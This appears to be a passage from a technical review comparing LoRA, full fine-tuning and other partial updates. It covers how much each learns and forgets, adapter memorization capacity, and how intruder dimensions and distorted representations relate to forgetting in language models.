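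LoRA does far worse on raw text than the fine-tuning result alone would suggest. One difference between the two experiments is that the fine-tuning runs repeated the same 73 million tokens many times, whereas the raw code was new throughout. A full update can fit a small, repeated dataset very closely, and it may do considerable damage while its test score barely changes. Full updates with a standard remedy for overfitting, either weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) or attention dropout (which randomly switches off some of the connections between tokens), learned as much as LoRA at rank 256 but forgot far more. When asked for 50 solutions to a problem, the LoRA model also gave more distinct answers than the fully updated model, though fewer than the original.

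This advantage did not carry over to other fine-tuning data. On mathematical word problems, the full update scored 0.641 after two passes and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.625 after four, and retention was 0.599 for both. On a broad mixture of conversations, science, code and mathematics, the full update did best after two passes, scoring 0.324 on GSM8K with a retention of 0.660, compared with 0.296 and 0.653 for LoRA at rank 256. The full update forgot more than LoRA only when training continued to six passes, and by then its GSM8K score had also dropped.

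A forgetting score can be misleading without a learning score beside it. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on four classification tasks in a row. The full update lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while rank-8 LoRA lost 0.6. The full update still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

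These figures imply that, just after training on each task, the full update averaged about 79% and LoRA about 60%. Always choosing the more common answer on these four tests would also score about 60%, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, which probably limited how much LoRA learned. The paper attributes LoRA's stability to its frozen weights, and reports that forgetting drops sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters are frozen. But freezing nearly everything at a fixed learning rate also limits what the model can learn, and the forgetting score can't distinguish better retention from less learning.

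### Many partial updates on one benchmark

Partial updates other than LoRA may offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared ten partial updates, including LoRA, with a full update. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 50,000 worked mathematics problems or 23,000 medical questions. The target score is the average accuracy on tests of the new subject. The general score averages three tests of following instructions, recalling facts and general reasoning. Each cell of the table gives the target score, then the general score.

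| Update | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, medicine | Llama, mathematics | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.3 / 47.0 | 46.4 / 47.0 | 27.8 / 53.0 | 41.4 / 53.0 |
| Full update | 50.6 / 34.2 | 53.6 / 34.4 | 33.9 / 39.8 | 44.3 / 26.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 / 39.2 | 47.9 / 36.1 | 24.1 / 36.6 | 38.3 / 28.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44.9 / 34.9 | 47.9 / 34.9 | 25.0 / 37.6 | 39.2 / 29.2 |
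| Orthogonal, 32 × 32 blocks | 46.9 / 44.4 | 48.6 / 42.4 | 30.6 / 40.7 | 39.5 / 40.5 |

With Qwen on mathematics, the full update gained 15.3 points on the target tests and lost 12.7 on the general ones. LoRA at rank 16 learned less but forgot almost as much, gaining 9.6 points and losing 12.1. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the old weight matrices, gained 11.6 and lost only 2.6. On Llama, LoRA at rank 8 lowered both target and general scores in both subjects, and in mathematics it did worse than the full update on both.

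A partial update can forget as much as a full update while learning less, so changing fewer parameters doesn't necessarily do less harm. It can also preserve general ability while making the model worse in the target domain. When Qwen was adapted to medicine with (IA)³, which only rescales activations, its general score rose slightly but its medical score fell from 46.4 to 30.1.

The evidence for orthogonal fine-tuning is weaker than the 2.6-point loss suggests. Doubling the block size to 64 raised the loss to 11.0 points without improving the gain. LoRA's loss fell from 12.1 points at rank 16 to 8.8 at rank 32, even though the higher rank trains more parameters. Huang and colleagues ran each setting once, and jumps like these suggest that chance could shift a general score by several points. With the smallest updates, orthogonal fine-tuning (16 × 16 blocks) and LoRA (rank 4) both gained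 7.0 points, and lost 4.4 and 5.3 points respectively.

The medical results are more consistent. On both models, all four block sizes kept a higher general score than any of the four LoRA ranks. On Qwen, the largest blocks also had a higher medical score (52.4) than any LoRA run. However, some of the benchmark's authors helped invent orthogonal fine-tuning, and no comparable results exist for raw text.

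Huang and colleagues also show that a method's best trade-off may not come at the end of a run. When they scaled the finished rotation back to 0.4 of its strength, the mathematics score of the 32 × 32 version rose from 46.9 to 48.1 and its general score from 44.4 to 47.5. Rankings of finished models therefore partly reflect how far each method overshot its best trade-off.

The researchers then replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Qwen's mathematics score rose by 12.3 points with the full update, 11.6 with rank-8 LoRA and 12.6 with orthogonal fine-tuning. The general score also rose with all three methods, by between 1.3 and 1.9 points, so the choice of parameters hardly mattered here. The large losses in fine-tuning must therefore depend on the training data and objective as well as on how many parameters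 change. Continual pre-training uses yet another objective, so neither set of results applies to it directly.

### Equal forgetting in translation

Translation allows a clear test of retention because researchers can fine-tune a model on some language pairs and test it on others. Liu and Niehues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They trained on 117,000 sentence pairs in one experiment and 54 million in another, all with English on one side. They then tested translation between the non-English languages, and into or out of languages missing from the training data.

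In Liu and Niehues's study, a full update and rank-8 LoRA caused comparable amounts of forgetting. LoRA adapted all the main matrices, so the result isn't due to leaving out part of the model. The comparison is shown in scatter plots without an average for each method, so a modest difference could still exist. Dataset size and model size had clearer effects. Forgetting was slight after training on the small dataset and much stronger after training on the large one, and smaller models forgot more.

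Even a light partial update could do serious damage, however. After rank-8 LoRA on the small dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered in the right language only 22% of the time when asked to translate between two non-English languages, down from 85% before fine-tuning. It had learned from the training data to respond to German input, for example, with English output. When the training and test instructions were written in the target language instead, with the same method and sentence pairs, the figure was 82%, and translation quality was higher than the original model's.

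### Forgetting in the output and inside the network

A model can fail an old test because its internal representations have changed, or because its output layer no longer reads them correctly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, separate these causes in models that learn a sequence of classification tasks. They take measurements at three points, which they call interfaces:

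- The trained head is the output layer as it stands after all the training. Its accuracy is what a user would see.
- A probe is a new classifier that the researchers train on the frozen internal activations. It shows how much information about the old task someone could still recover.
- The backbone diagnostic uses no trained classifier. It tests whether examples with the same label still lie close together in the activations, mainly by sorting them into clusters and comparing the clusters with the labels.

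At each point, stability is measured by backward transfer, and plasticity by how much the score on a task rises when the model trains on that task.

They compared LoRA with a full update on Llama-3.2-1B, using Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that the model has to sort by purpose. At the trained head, both methods forgot almost everything, with a backward transfer below −82 points. The backbone diagnostic gave −1.91 for LoRA and −3.71 for the full update. LoRA was therefore more stable inside the network, but its plasticity was less than half that of the full update (2.70 compared with 6.06).

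Kim and colleagues interpret this as LoRA gaining stability by giving up plasticity. The figures don't show a better trade-off for LoRA, which lost about 0.71 points for every point it gained, while the full update lost about 0.61. Forgetting also tends to grow faster than learning, so a full update stopped at LoRA's level of learning would probably have lost even less per point gained. This is a guess, because each method has only one pair of scores, but LoRA's greater stability alone is not enough to recommend it.

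Plain sequential training left an average accuracy of 11.1% across all tasks and three models. Retraining only the output layer on the task being tested, with everything else frozen, raised the average to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for training on all the tasks together. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore in the output layer. This retraining uses old data that a deployed model might not have, so 74.7% measures recoverable accuracy rather than the accuracy a user would get.

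The output problem is larger in these experiments than in continual pre-training, because each new task brings new labels and the model learns to prefer the most recent ones. Continual pre-training keeps the same vocabulary and next-token objective throughout, and standard LoRA leaves the output layer frozen. The distinction between lost knowledge and lost access still applies to training on raw text, but the differences between the head and the rest of the network should be smaller.

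### Why the results disagree

The learning rate is probably the largest source of confusion. It sets the size of each training step, and LoRA usually needs a higher one than a full update. When Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rates in fine-tuning, LoRA's were ten to twenty times as high. LoRA was also more sensitive to the choice of rate. None of the other rates they tried reached 90% of its best score, whereas for the full update, two others did on code and three on mathematics.

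| Experiment | Kind of training | Rate for full update | Rate for LoRA | LoRA rate relative to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, code | Continual pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1× |
| Biderman and colleagues, mathematics | Continual pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 4× |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 4× |
| Pandey | Fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 1× |
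| Best rates for code in Biderman and colleagues' search | Fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10× |
| Best rates for mathematics in the same search | Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 20× |

Learning rates aren't comparable between studies, because models and optimizers differ, but the ratios are informative. Biderman and colleagues report an exhaustive search for each method, but they publish results from it only for fine-tuning. In their continual pre-training on code, LoRA and the full update ran at the same rate. If LoRA would have done better at a higher rate, it could have learned the same amount from fewer tokens, and the estimate that it needs four times the compute is too high. It would probably also have forgotten more. It isn't known whether LoRA would still have forgotten less than the full update for the same amount of learning, and this is the main weakness in the best available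 evidence on raw text.

Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every partial update and don't report tuning it. A single rate is hard to justify for methods as different as a rotation, a low-rank product and a set of scaling factors. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions of the old weights, fell to 0.7% on mathematics with Llama. That looks like a failed training run, which a lower rate might have prevented. LoRA's poor results on the same model may also be partly due to the rate, so we can't conclude from them that LoRA must do worse than a full update there.

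Rank also affects the comparison, partly through LoRA's scaling factor α/r. If α stays fixed, raising the rank from 16 to 256 makes this factor 16 times smaller. Biderman and colleagues avoided this by setting α to twice the rank. In fine-tuning at rank 256, an α of 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate, and in continual pre-training on mathematics the same rule beat the alternative they tried. Studies that raise the rank without adjusting α may wrongly conclude that rank makes no difference. *How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of ranks in fine-tuning on questions and answers and found that LoRA could match or beat a full update, particularly on reasoning tasks and at specific ranks, so a result at one rank may not hold at another.

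LoRA may have helped with code but not with mathematics because the code differed more from the old training data. The mathematical web pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, and the retention tests are also in English. If the new text resembles the old, a full update causes less forgetting, so restricting the update has less to prevent. Liu and Niehues suggest this as the reason for their own result, since their models could already translate well before fine-tuning. The broad fine-tuning mixture fits the same pattern. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment here varied only the difference between new and old data. In the continual pre-training runs, for example, the ratio of learning rates also differed between code and mathematics.

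Finally, the retention tests measure different things. Biderman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and checked which option the model rated most probable, so a change in how the model writes its answers couldn't affect the result much. Huang and colleagues had the models write answers within a context of only 1,024 tokens. The models had just trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, so some may have run out of room before answering. In an additional test on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, Llama scored 12.7% after a full update on mathematics and 12.2% after rank-8 LoRA. Random guessing would score 50%, so these models had most likely stopped answering in the expected form, and their scores are weak evidence of how much common sense either update had erased.

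## How much new material can a partial update hold?

A partial update can store roughly two to three and a half bits of new information per trainable parameter. For rank-16 LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the lower figure comes to about 10 megabytes, far less than the information in a billion tokens of text. But a model can learn from a text without storing it word for word, so a developer can't use this figure to predict when learning will stop. In fine-tuning, LoRA learns as fast as a full update until the data exceed its capacity, and then learns more slowly. Low capacity does little to protect old abilities, because an update can badly damage them while storing very little new material.

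### Bits per trainable parameter

Capacity is the largest amount of new information that training can store in a given set of parameters. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. A parameter stored at 16-bit precision can't hold more than 16 bits, and in practice training uses only a fraction of that.

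The usual figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained whole models on synthetic facts, whose information content they could count exactly. The models stored 2 bits per parameter even at 8-bit weight precision. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models.

Both figures describe models in which every parameter was trainable. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) instead measures the capacity of adapters, by training them on larger and larger sets of sequences and recording the most bits they store. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and rank-16 LoRA on all the matrices reached 86% of the full model's value. On Qwen2.5, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter.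 So an adapter parameter holds nearly as much as one in an ordinary model, at least in memorization tests, which are not continual pre-training on real text.

Longer training raises the number of bits stored per parameter. The rank-16 adapter stored 2.91 with the shortest training budget and 3.40 with one sixteen times as long. Adapters given more sequences than they could hold stored no more bits in total, and sometimes fewer.

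### An estimate for one and twenty billion tokens

The training loss roughly measures the information in a text. A token predicted with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is one bit. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss of a language model at around one bit per token. The total loss over the first pass through a corpus is an upper limit on the bits a model needs to memorize it, so memorizing a billion tokens takes at most about a billion bits.

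| Update to Llama-2-7B | Trained parameters | Room at 2 bits each | Share of 1 billion tokens | Share of 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 8% | 0.4% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits | All | 6% |
| Full update | 6.74 billion | 13.5 billion bits | All | 67% |

At 3.4 bits per parameter, every capacity in the table would be 70% larger, but a rank-16 update would still hold only a small part of either corpus. The last row overstates the capacity of a full update, because a finished model's weights already hold what it learned in pre-training. Even at that capacity, a full update could not memorize 20 billion tokens. Full updates still learn from corpora of that size, so useful learning can't require memorizing the text.

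The estimate counts only one bit per token, for what the old model can't predict. A token picked at random from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 15 bits. The unpredictable part will be larger for text in an unfamiliar language or field.

But much of the remainder isn't worth storing, such as an author's choice between two synonyms or the names of people no other document mentions. Storing these details helps a model recite the corpus but not predict new text from the same field. Thinking Machines Lab therefore considers the one-bit estimate too high for learning that generalizes, and calls the true requirement an open question.

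In an invented example, a run over 20 billion new tokens lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.90 bits per token, with an average of 0.92 during training. Encoding the corpus during training takes 18.4 billion bits, while the finished model would encode the same amount of fresh text in 18.0 billion. The difference, 0.4 billion bits, is a rough measure of the useful information that training put into the weights. A rank-256 update has room for three times this amount, and a rank-16 update for only a fifth of it. On these numbers, the developer would need a fairly high rank, but far fewer parameters than it would take to memorize the text.

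### When LoRA keeps up with a full update

Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA runs out of capacity during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on a set of instructions with answers, and for one epoch on part of a set of worked reasoning problems. They used ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate at each.

High-rank LoRA and the full update had nearly the same loss curve, which fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. At lower ranks, the loss followed this curve at first, then fell more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. LoRA therefore matched the full update as long as its parameters had enough capacity to store the new information in the data.

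Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. With the method Thinking Machines Lab used, each attempt at a problem ends in one reward, which carries about one bit of information. One of their runs made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives about 320,000 bits in total. Even rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, and it learned as well as the full update.

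In fine-tuning, the choice of layers mattered as well as the number of parameters. LoRA on attention matrices alone did clearly worse than LoRA on feed-forward matrices alone, even with slightly more parameters (250 million at rank 256, compared with 240 million at rank 128). Applying LoRA to both did no better than applying it to the feed-forward matrices alone. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports a similar difference in storage. With about 37,000 parameters each, attention adapters stored 2.03 bits per parameter and feed-forward adapters stored 3.06. Thinking Machines Lab suggest that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how a model responds to training, so LoRA behaves like a full update only if it includes them.

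The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for a full update. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the ratio seemed closer to 15, probably because B starts at zero and changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines Lab have no good explanation for the tenfold ratio. Their attempted derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and their α of 32.

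Rank can also look unimportant in a short run if α stays fixed, as it did here. In the first step, each of the r directions contributes the same amount on average, and dividing their sum by r cancels the effect of having more of them. All ranks therefore follow the same curve at first, and only a longer run shows which ones are too low to hold the new material.

LoRA can also fall behind for reasons other than limited capacity. On 10,000 of the reasoning problems, its performance fell more than the full update's as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. A developer who sees LoRA fall behind should check the batch size and learning rate before buying memory for a higher rank.

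The same caution applies to Biderman and colleagues' continual pre-training runs, where too low a learning rate may explain part of LoRA's lag on code. On mathematics, the plateau at rank 256 is consistent with a nearly full adapter. But rank 16 never improved, and an adapter that is filling up should improve at first. Capacity probably limited some of these runs, but nobody has measured by how much.

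### A law for memorizing exact text

A more precise relation between rank and learning would let a developer choose a rank in advance. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, propose one for fine-tuning, which they call the parametric memory law:

ΔL = C·r^α·ℓ^(−β) + b.

Here ΔL is the fall in average loss per token on the text the model has to memorize, r is the rank, and ℓ is the text's length in tokens. C depends on the model and the data, and b is an offset. The exponent α (unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant) sets how fast the gain grows with rank, and β sets how fast it shrinks as the text gets longer. Both exponents are positive.

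They trained instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to produce a passage in response to a fixed prompt. The passages ran from 50 to 10,000 tokens, with none, some or all of their tokens replaced by random ones. In the main results, LoRA adapted only one kind of matrix in one or two layers, with ranks from 1 to 16 for Llama and from 1 to 256 for Qwen. Across all the mixtures of real and random tokens, the formula explained 98.7% of the variation in ΔL for Llama and 98.3% for Qwen. The fit excludes runs whose final loss was 0.69 or lower.

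Xu and colleagues report how well their law fits but not the values of C, α, β and b. The exponents would show whether an adapter behaves like a store of fixed size. The total fall in loss over the passage is ℓ times ΔL. If training had filled a fixed store, that total would stay the same as the passage grew, so β would be 1 and b would be 0. If the store's capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, α would be 1. Without the values, a developer knows the shape of the relation but can't use it to choose a rank.

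A low average loss does not guarantee that the model can recite the passage. If a model always outputs its most probable token, the correct token is certain to appear when its probability is above 0.5. Even if the average loss is near zero, a few tokens may have lower probabilities, and a wrong output at any of them can make the rest of the recitation wrong.

Those few tokens also show that the law reflects ordinary training more than capacity. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen with rank 128 reproduced an average of 40% of the tokens in entirely random passages, across all lengths. When Xu and colleagues trained only on tokens whose probability was still below 0.5, the same rank reproduced 100%, so the adapter had enough capacity in both cases. Rank 128 on one such matrix has about two million parameters, while 10,000 random tokens from Qwen's vocabulary carry only about 170,000 bits.

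### Do low ranks store more per parameter?

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied both the LoRA rank and the number of facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two kinds of question-answer pairs: invented names with phone numbers, and false statements that contradict what the models know, such as that Paris is in Italy. The rank ranged from 2 to 1,024, and the facts took up 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

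At each rank, recall stayed high up to a certain number of facts and then dropped sharply. Higher ranks held more facts before the drop. In a test with 64,000 tokens of phone numbers, a single adapter of rank 32 was past its saturation point. Eight adapters of rank 4, with the same total number of parameters, still gave accurate answers when each held 8,000 tokens and the researchers always chose the right one for the question. Choosing adapters automatically is harder. In a test on research papers, picking the adapter by text similarity gave worse answers than training one adapter on everything.

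Back and colleagues define an adapter's efficiency as the largest number of tokens it can hold before recall falls below a set level, divided by its number of parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, such as 4, and declined at higher ranks, so they conclude that small adapters store more per parameter.

This decline is hard to interpret because the largest set in the experiment had only 20,000 tokens. Doubling the rank doubles the parameters, so efficiency stays level only if the adapter holds twice as many tokens. If rank 4 can hold 8,000 tokens, as in the test with eight adapters, then no rank above 10 could have matched rank 4's efficiency, however much it could really hold.

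The saturation points are also far below the limit of about 2 bits per parameter. A question and answer from the phone book take roughly 25 tokens, so 64,000 tokens hold about 2,600 numbers, or 85,000 bits. Rank-32 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million parameters, so this is about a thousandth of a bit per parameter. The amount of training is a more likely cause of the drop in recall. Each adapter trained for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step. If each example was one entry, the single large adapter trained on each number about five times, while the small ones trained on each of theirs nearly forty times. This difference in repetition alone could produce the drop.

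One of their experiments did use raw text, which brings it closer to continual pre-training. They trained rank-16 LoRA on the introductions of recent research papers, which averaged 947 tokens each, and had GPT-4.1 grade the model's answers to questions about each paper from 0 to 10. Llama scored 3.2 after training on the raw text and 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers made from it. For Qwen, the scores were 4.6 and 5.4. Since 947 tokens can't fill a rank-16 adapter, the low scores on raw text must have another cause. Part of the cause is probably that the test consisted of questions, which the raw text didn't train the models to answer.

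### Configured rank and effective rank

Raising the rank may add less usable room than the parameter count suggests. Each direction in an update has a strength, known as its singular value. If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, a high-rank update behaves much like a low-rank one. To measure this, Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, use the effective rank,

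exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of direction i in the sum of all the singular values. With four directions of equal strength, the effective rank is 4. If one has 85% of the total and the others have 5% each, it is only 1.8.

Sawada and Goyal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a million tokens of mathematics problems, Czech–English translations and instructions in Hausa, adapting one feed-forward matrix per layer. The effective rank rose proportionally less than the configured rank. It was 145 (57% of the configured rank) at rank 256, 265 (52%) at rank 512, and 361 (40%) at rank 896, the highest these matrices allow.

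A low effective rank may only mean that the data needed no more, so it doesn't prove a shortage of capacity. A rank-256 update has about 35 million parameters here, while a million tokens of this material contain a few million bits at most. Continual pre-training on billions of tokens might use the update's directions more evenly, but these results can't show whether it does.

Sawada and Goyal also added a loss term that rewards evenly spread updates. At rank 512, a small weight on this term brought the effective rank close to the configured one, but the model fitted the training data about as well as before. The newly used directions evidently held little extra new material. At rank 4, a larger weight worsened the fit, raising training perplexity from 6.10 to 6.60. Effective rank measures how evenly an update spreads over its directions, so it is only loosely related to the number of bits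 the update can hold.

### Limited room does not protect old abilities

An adapter with little capacity can still badly damage a model, because capacity measures how many different updates the adapter can represent, not how much any one of them changes the model. For example, an adapter could have one trainable number that multiplies all the output scores from which the model computes its probabilities. It could store hardly any facts, but if training set the number to zero, every token would become equally probable and the model would lose all its abilities.

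Real training wouldn't do this, because it would ruin performance on the new data too. With ordinary LoRA, lower capacity usually goes with less forgetting. When Sawada and Goyal raised the rank from 4 to 512, perplexity on the training data fell from 6.10 to 4.38, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, their main test of forgetting, rose from 13.62 to 15.53. Methods with far fewer parameters forgot even less because they couldn't learn as much. In a separate comparison, their Wikipedia perplexity was 13.0 to 13.2, but their training perplexity never got below 9.7.

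When the models had learned similar amounts, the number of trainable parameters predicted forgetting poorly. LoRA-XS, a variant that trains a small matrix between two frozen ones, had 19 million trainable parameters at rank 896, compared with 120 million for standard LoRA. It fitted the new data slightly better (4.58 against 4.77) and forgot more of Wikipedia (21.4 against 19.6) but less of the program code.

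Forgetting also varied when the number of parameters stayed the same. At rank 896, rewarding standard LoRA for spreading its update evenly lowered Wikipedia perplexity from 19.6 to 15.3 and improved the fit to the new data from 4.77 to 4.38. A version of LoRA that limits the size of the update did almost as well, with 15.7 and 4.40. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the benefit of spreading an update evenly from the benefit of keeping it small.

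## Why can a small update damage old abilities?

A small update can damage old abilities by acting strongly in a few directions that old inputs depend on. This can happen even when few parameters are trained, and it can't be detected from the total size of the change. In fine-tuning, LoRA often adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which full updates almost never do. Weakening these directions afterwards restores part of what the model lost. If a developer merges one LoRA update after another into the same model, the directions accumulate, and LoRA can then cause more forgetting than a full update. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and the closest experiment to continual pre-training used small samples of text from eight domains.

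### Two updates of the same size

The experiments of Sawada and Goyal could not separate the size of an update from how evenly it is spread, but a short calculation can. Size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in ΔW. Take two changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, both with a norm of 1. The concentrated one is uv′, where u and v are vectors of length 1. It adds u to the output, scaled by how much of direction v the input contains. The spread one is a sum of 100 such terms in mutually perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 0.1, so its norm is also √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

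A random input of length 1 has, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction. Both updates therefore produce an average squared shift in the output of 1/4,096, or a typical shift of about 0.016. But the concentrated update shifts the output by 1 when an input of length 1 lies exactly along v, while the spread update can't shift it by more than 0.1 for any input of that length.

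Under the concentrated update, about two-thirds of random inputs move by less than 0.016, and a few move much further. A retention score averaged over many kinds of questions could fall by the same small amount under both updates, even if the concentrated one had ruined the model's answers to one kind.

A low-rank update must concentrate its change in relatively few directions. If it has rank r and norm 1, at least one direction must have a strength of 1/√r or more, which is 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.06 at rank 256. A full update of the same norm can spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, with a strength of 0.016 in each.

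Training strengthens directions that are common in the activations of the new text, and some old text may share them. Huang and colleagues measured this overlap in their fine-tuned models. They passed general test questions through the original model, computed how far the update would move each layer's output, and divided the squared shift by the squared length of the original output. Larger values were associated with more forgetting. A large shift isn't always harmful, though, because the damage also depends on the curvature of the old loss in that direction.

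### Intruder dimensions

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into terms like the ones above:

W = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

The vectors u and v are the singular vectors, and the terms run from the largest singular value σ to the smallest. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. For each new matrix, they compared the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values to every singular vector of the old matrix, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a new vector an intruder dimension if its highest cosine with any old vector is below a chosen threshold.

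An intruder may lie within the space that the old matrix used. Its squared cosines with a complete set of old singular vectors add up to 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 it must be a blend of at least five of them. The update has made this blend one of the matrix's strongest directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa, a much smaller model, at ranks up to 16. Full updates almost never produced intruders among the top ten singular vectors, and mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors and values. LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics behaved like a full update and produced no intruders.

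In both RoBERTa and the Llama models, the number of intruders correlated with forgetting but not significantly with accuracy on the new task. For rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa, across several learning rates and training lengths, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pre-training text was 0.97. For the Llama models, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA caused more forgetting than a full update. Keeping LoRA's scaling constant α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also produced more intruders and more forgetting, with equal accuracy on the new task. So two LoRA models can have the same rank and the same new-task score but forget very different amounts.

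To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each finished matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuv′.

The factor λ scales the intruder, so a value of 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematical word problems with rank-256 LoRA, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions, setting λ to 0.7 also reduced forgetting by a third, with no loss of accuracy. Values above 1 increased forgetting.

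In a control experiment, weakening a neighbouring singular vector from pre-training increased forgetting. This control is weak because we would expect removing part of the original matrix to do harm. A better test would be to weaken a different, equally large part of the update. Shrinking the whole update can also reduce forgetting, as Huang and colleagues found.

### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive how strong an update must be before it creates an intruder. For a square matrix with singular values σ₁ to σₚ, the threshold is

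θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²),

and z is a value just above the largest singular value. (Other shapes need a slightly longer formula.) For a large matrix of independent random numbers, the threshold works out at half the largest singular value. The formula assumes that the update's directions have no special relation to those of the old matrix.

An intruder appears when the update's strength in its strongest direction exceeds θ, whatever the update's total size. If θ were 0.5 in the earlier example, only the concentrated update would create an intruder.

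Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 LoRA adapters fine-tuned on mathematics or instructions, strengthening and weakening each update to find the threshold at which intruders appeared. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers would score 83%, but the median has to be measured first and can't distinguish one layer from another. Given a layer with intruders and one without, the formula ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

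Adapters with higher median thresholds also tended to reach serious forgetting at higher strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 16 adapters. One Llama-3.1-8B adapter had a median threshold of 1.74 times its trained strength. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.2 at the adapter's trained strength, 13.7 at double that strength, and 15,562 at four times.

When Xie and Alanwar compared changes of equal size, layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. The earlier experiment had not controlled for the size of the change. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of the layers of OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% of the layers of Llama and Qwen, and 91% of the layers of Mistral-7B. A LoRA recipe that is safe for one model may therefore damage another of the same size.

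Full updates stayed below the threshold in every layer, but they also cause forgetting, often more than LoRA does. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' single-task experiments on RoBERTa, full updates caused more forgetting than LoRA at the same accuracy. Intruders can explain some of LoRA's forgetting, but not forgetting in general. Their presence also doesn't mean that LoRA learns entirely new features. According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, LoRA favours features that were already common in the pre-training data, while full updates favour simple ones.

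### Distorted distances between representations

Weights only matter through the activations they produce, so Huang and colleagues also compared the activations of each fine-tuned model with those of the original on the same general test questions. Measuring only how far each activation vector moved would be misleading, because training could rotate all the vectors in a layer together. Every vector would move, but the distances between them would stay the same, so questions that the original model represented as similar would still be represented as similar.

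The main measure, the Procrustes residual, allows for this. It is the difference that remains after rotating the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible, relative to the size of the old activations. Another measure, CKA, compares the patterns of similarity between examples in the old and new activations, and equals 1 when the patterns match. The table gives averages for one representative part of the network. Forgetting is the drop in the general score, in percentage points.

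| Update | Procrustes residual | CKA | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| Full | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

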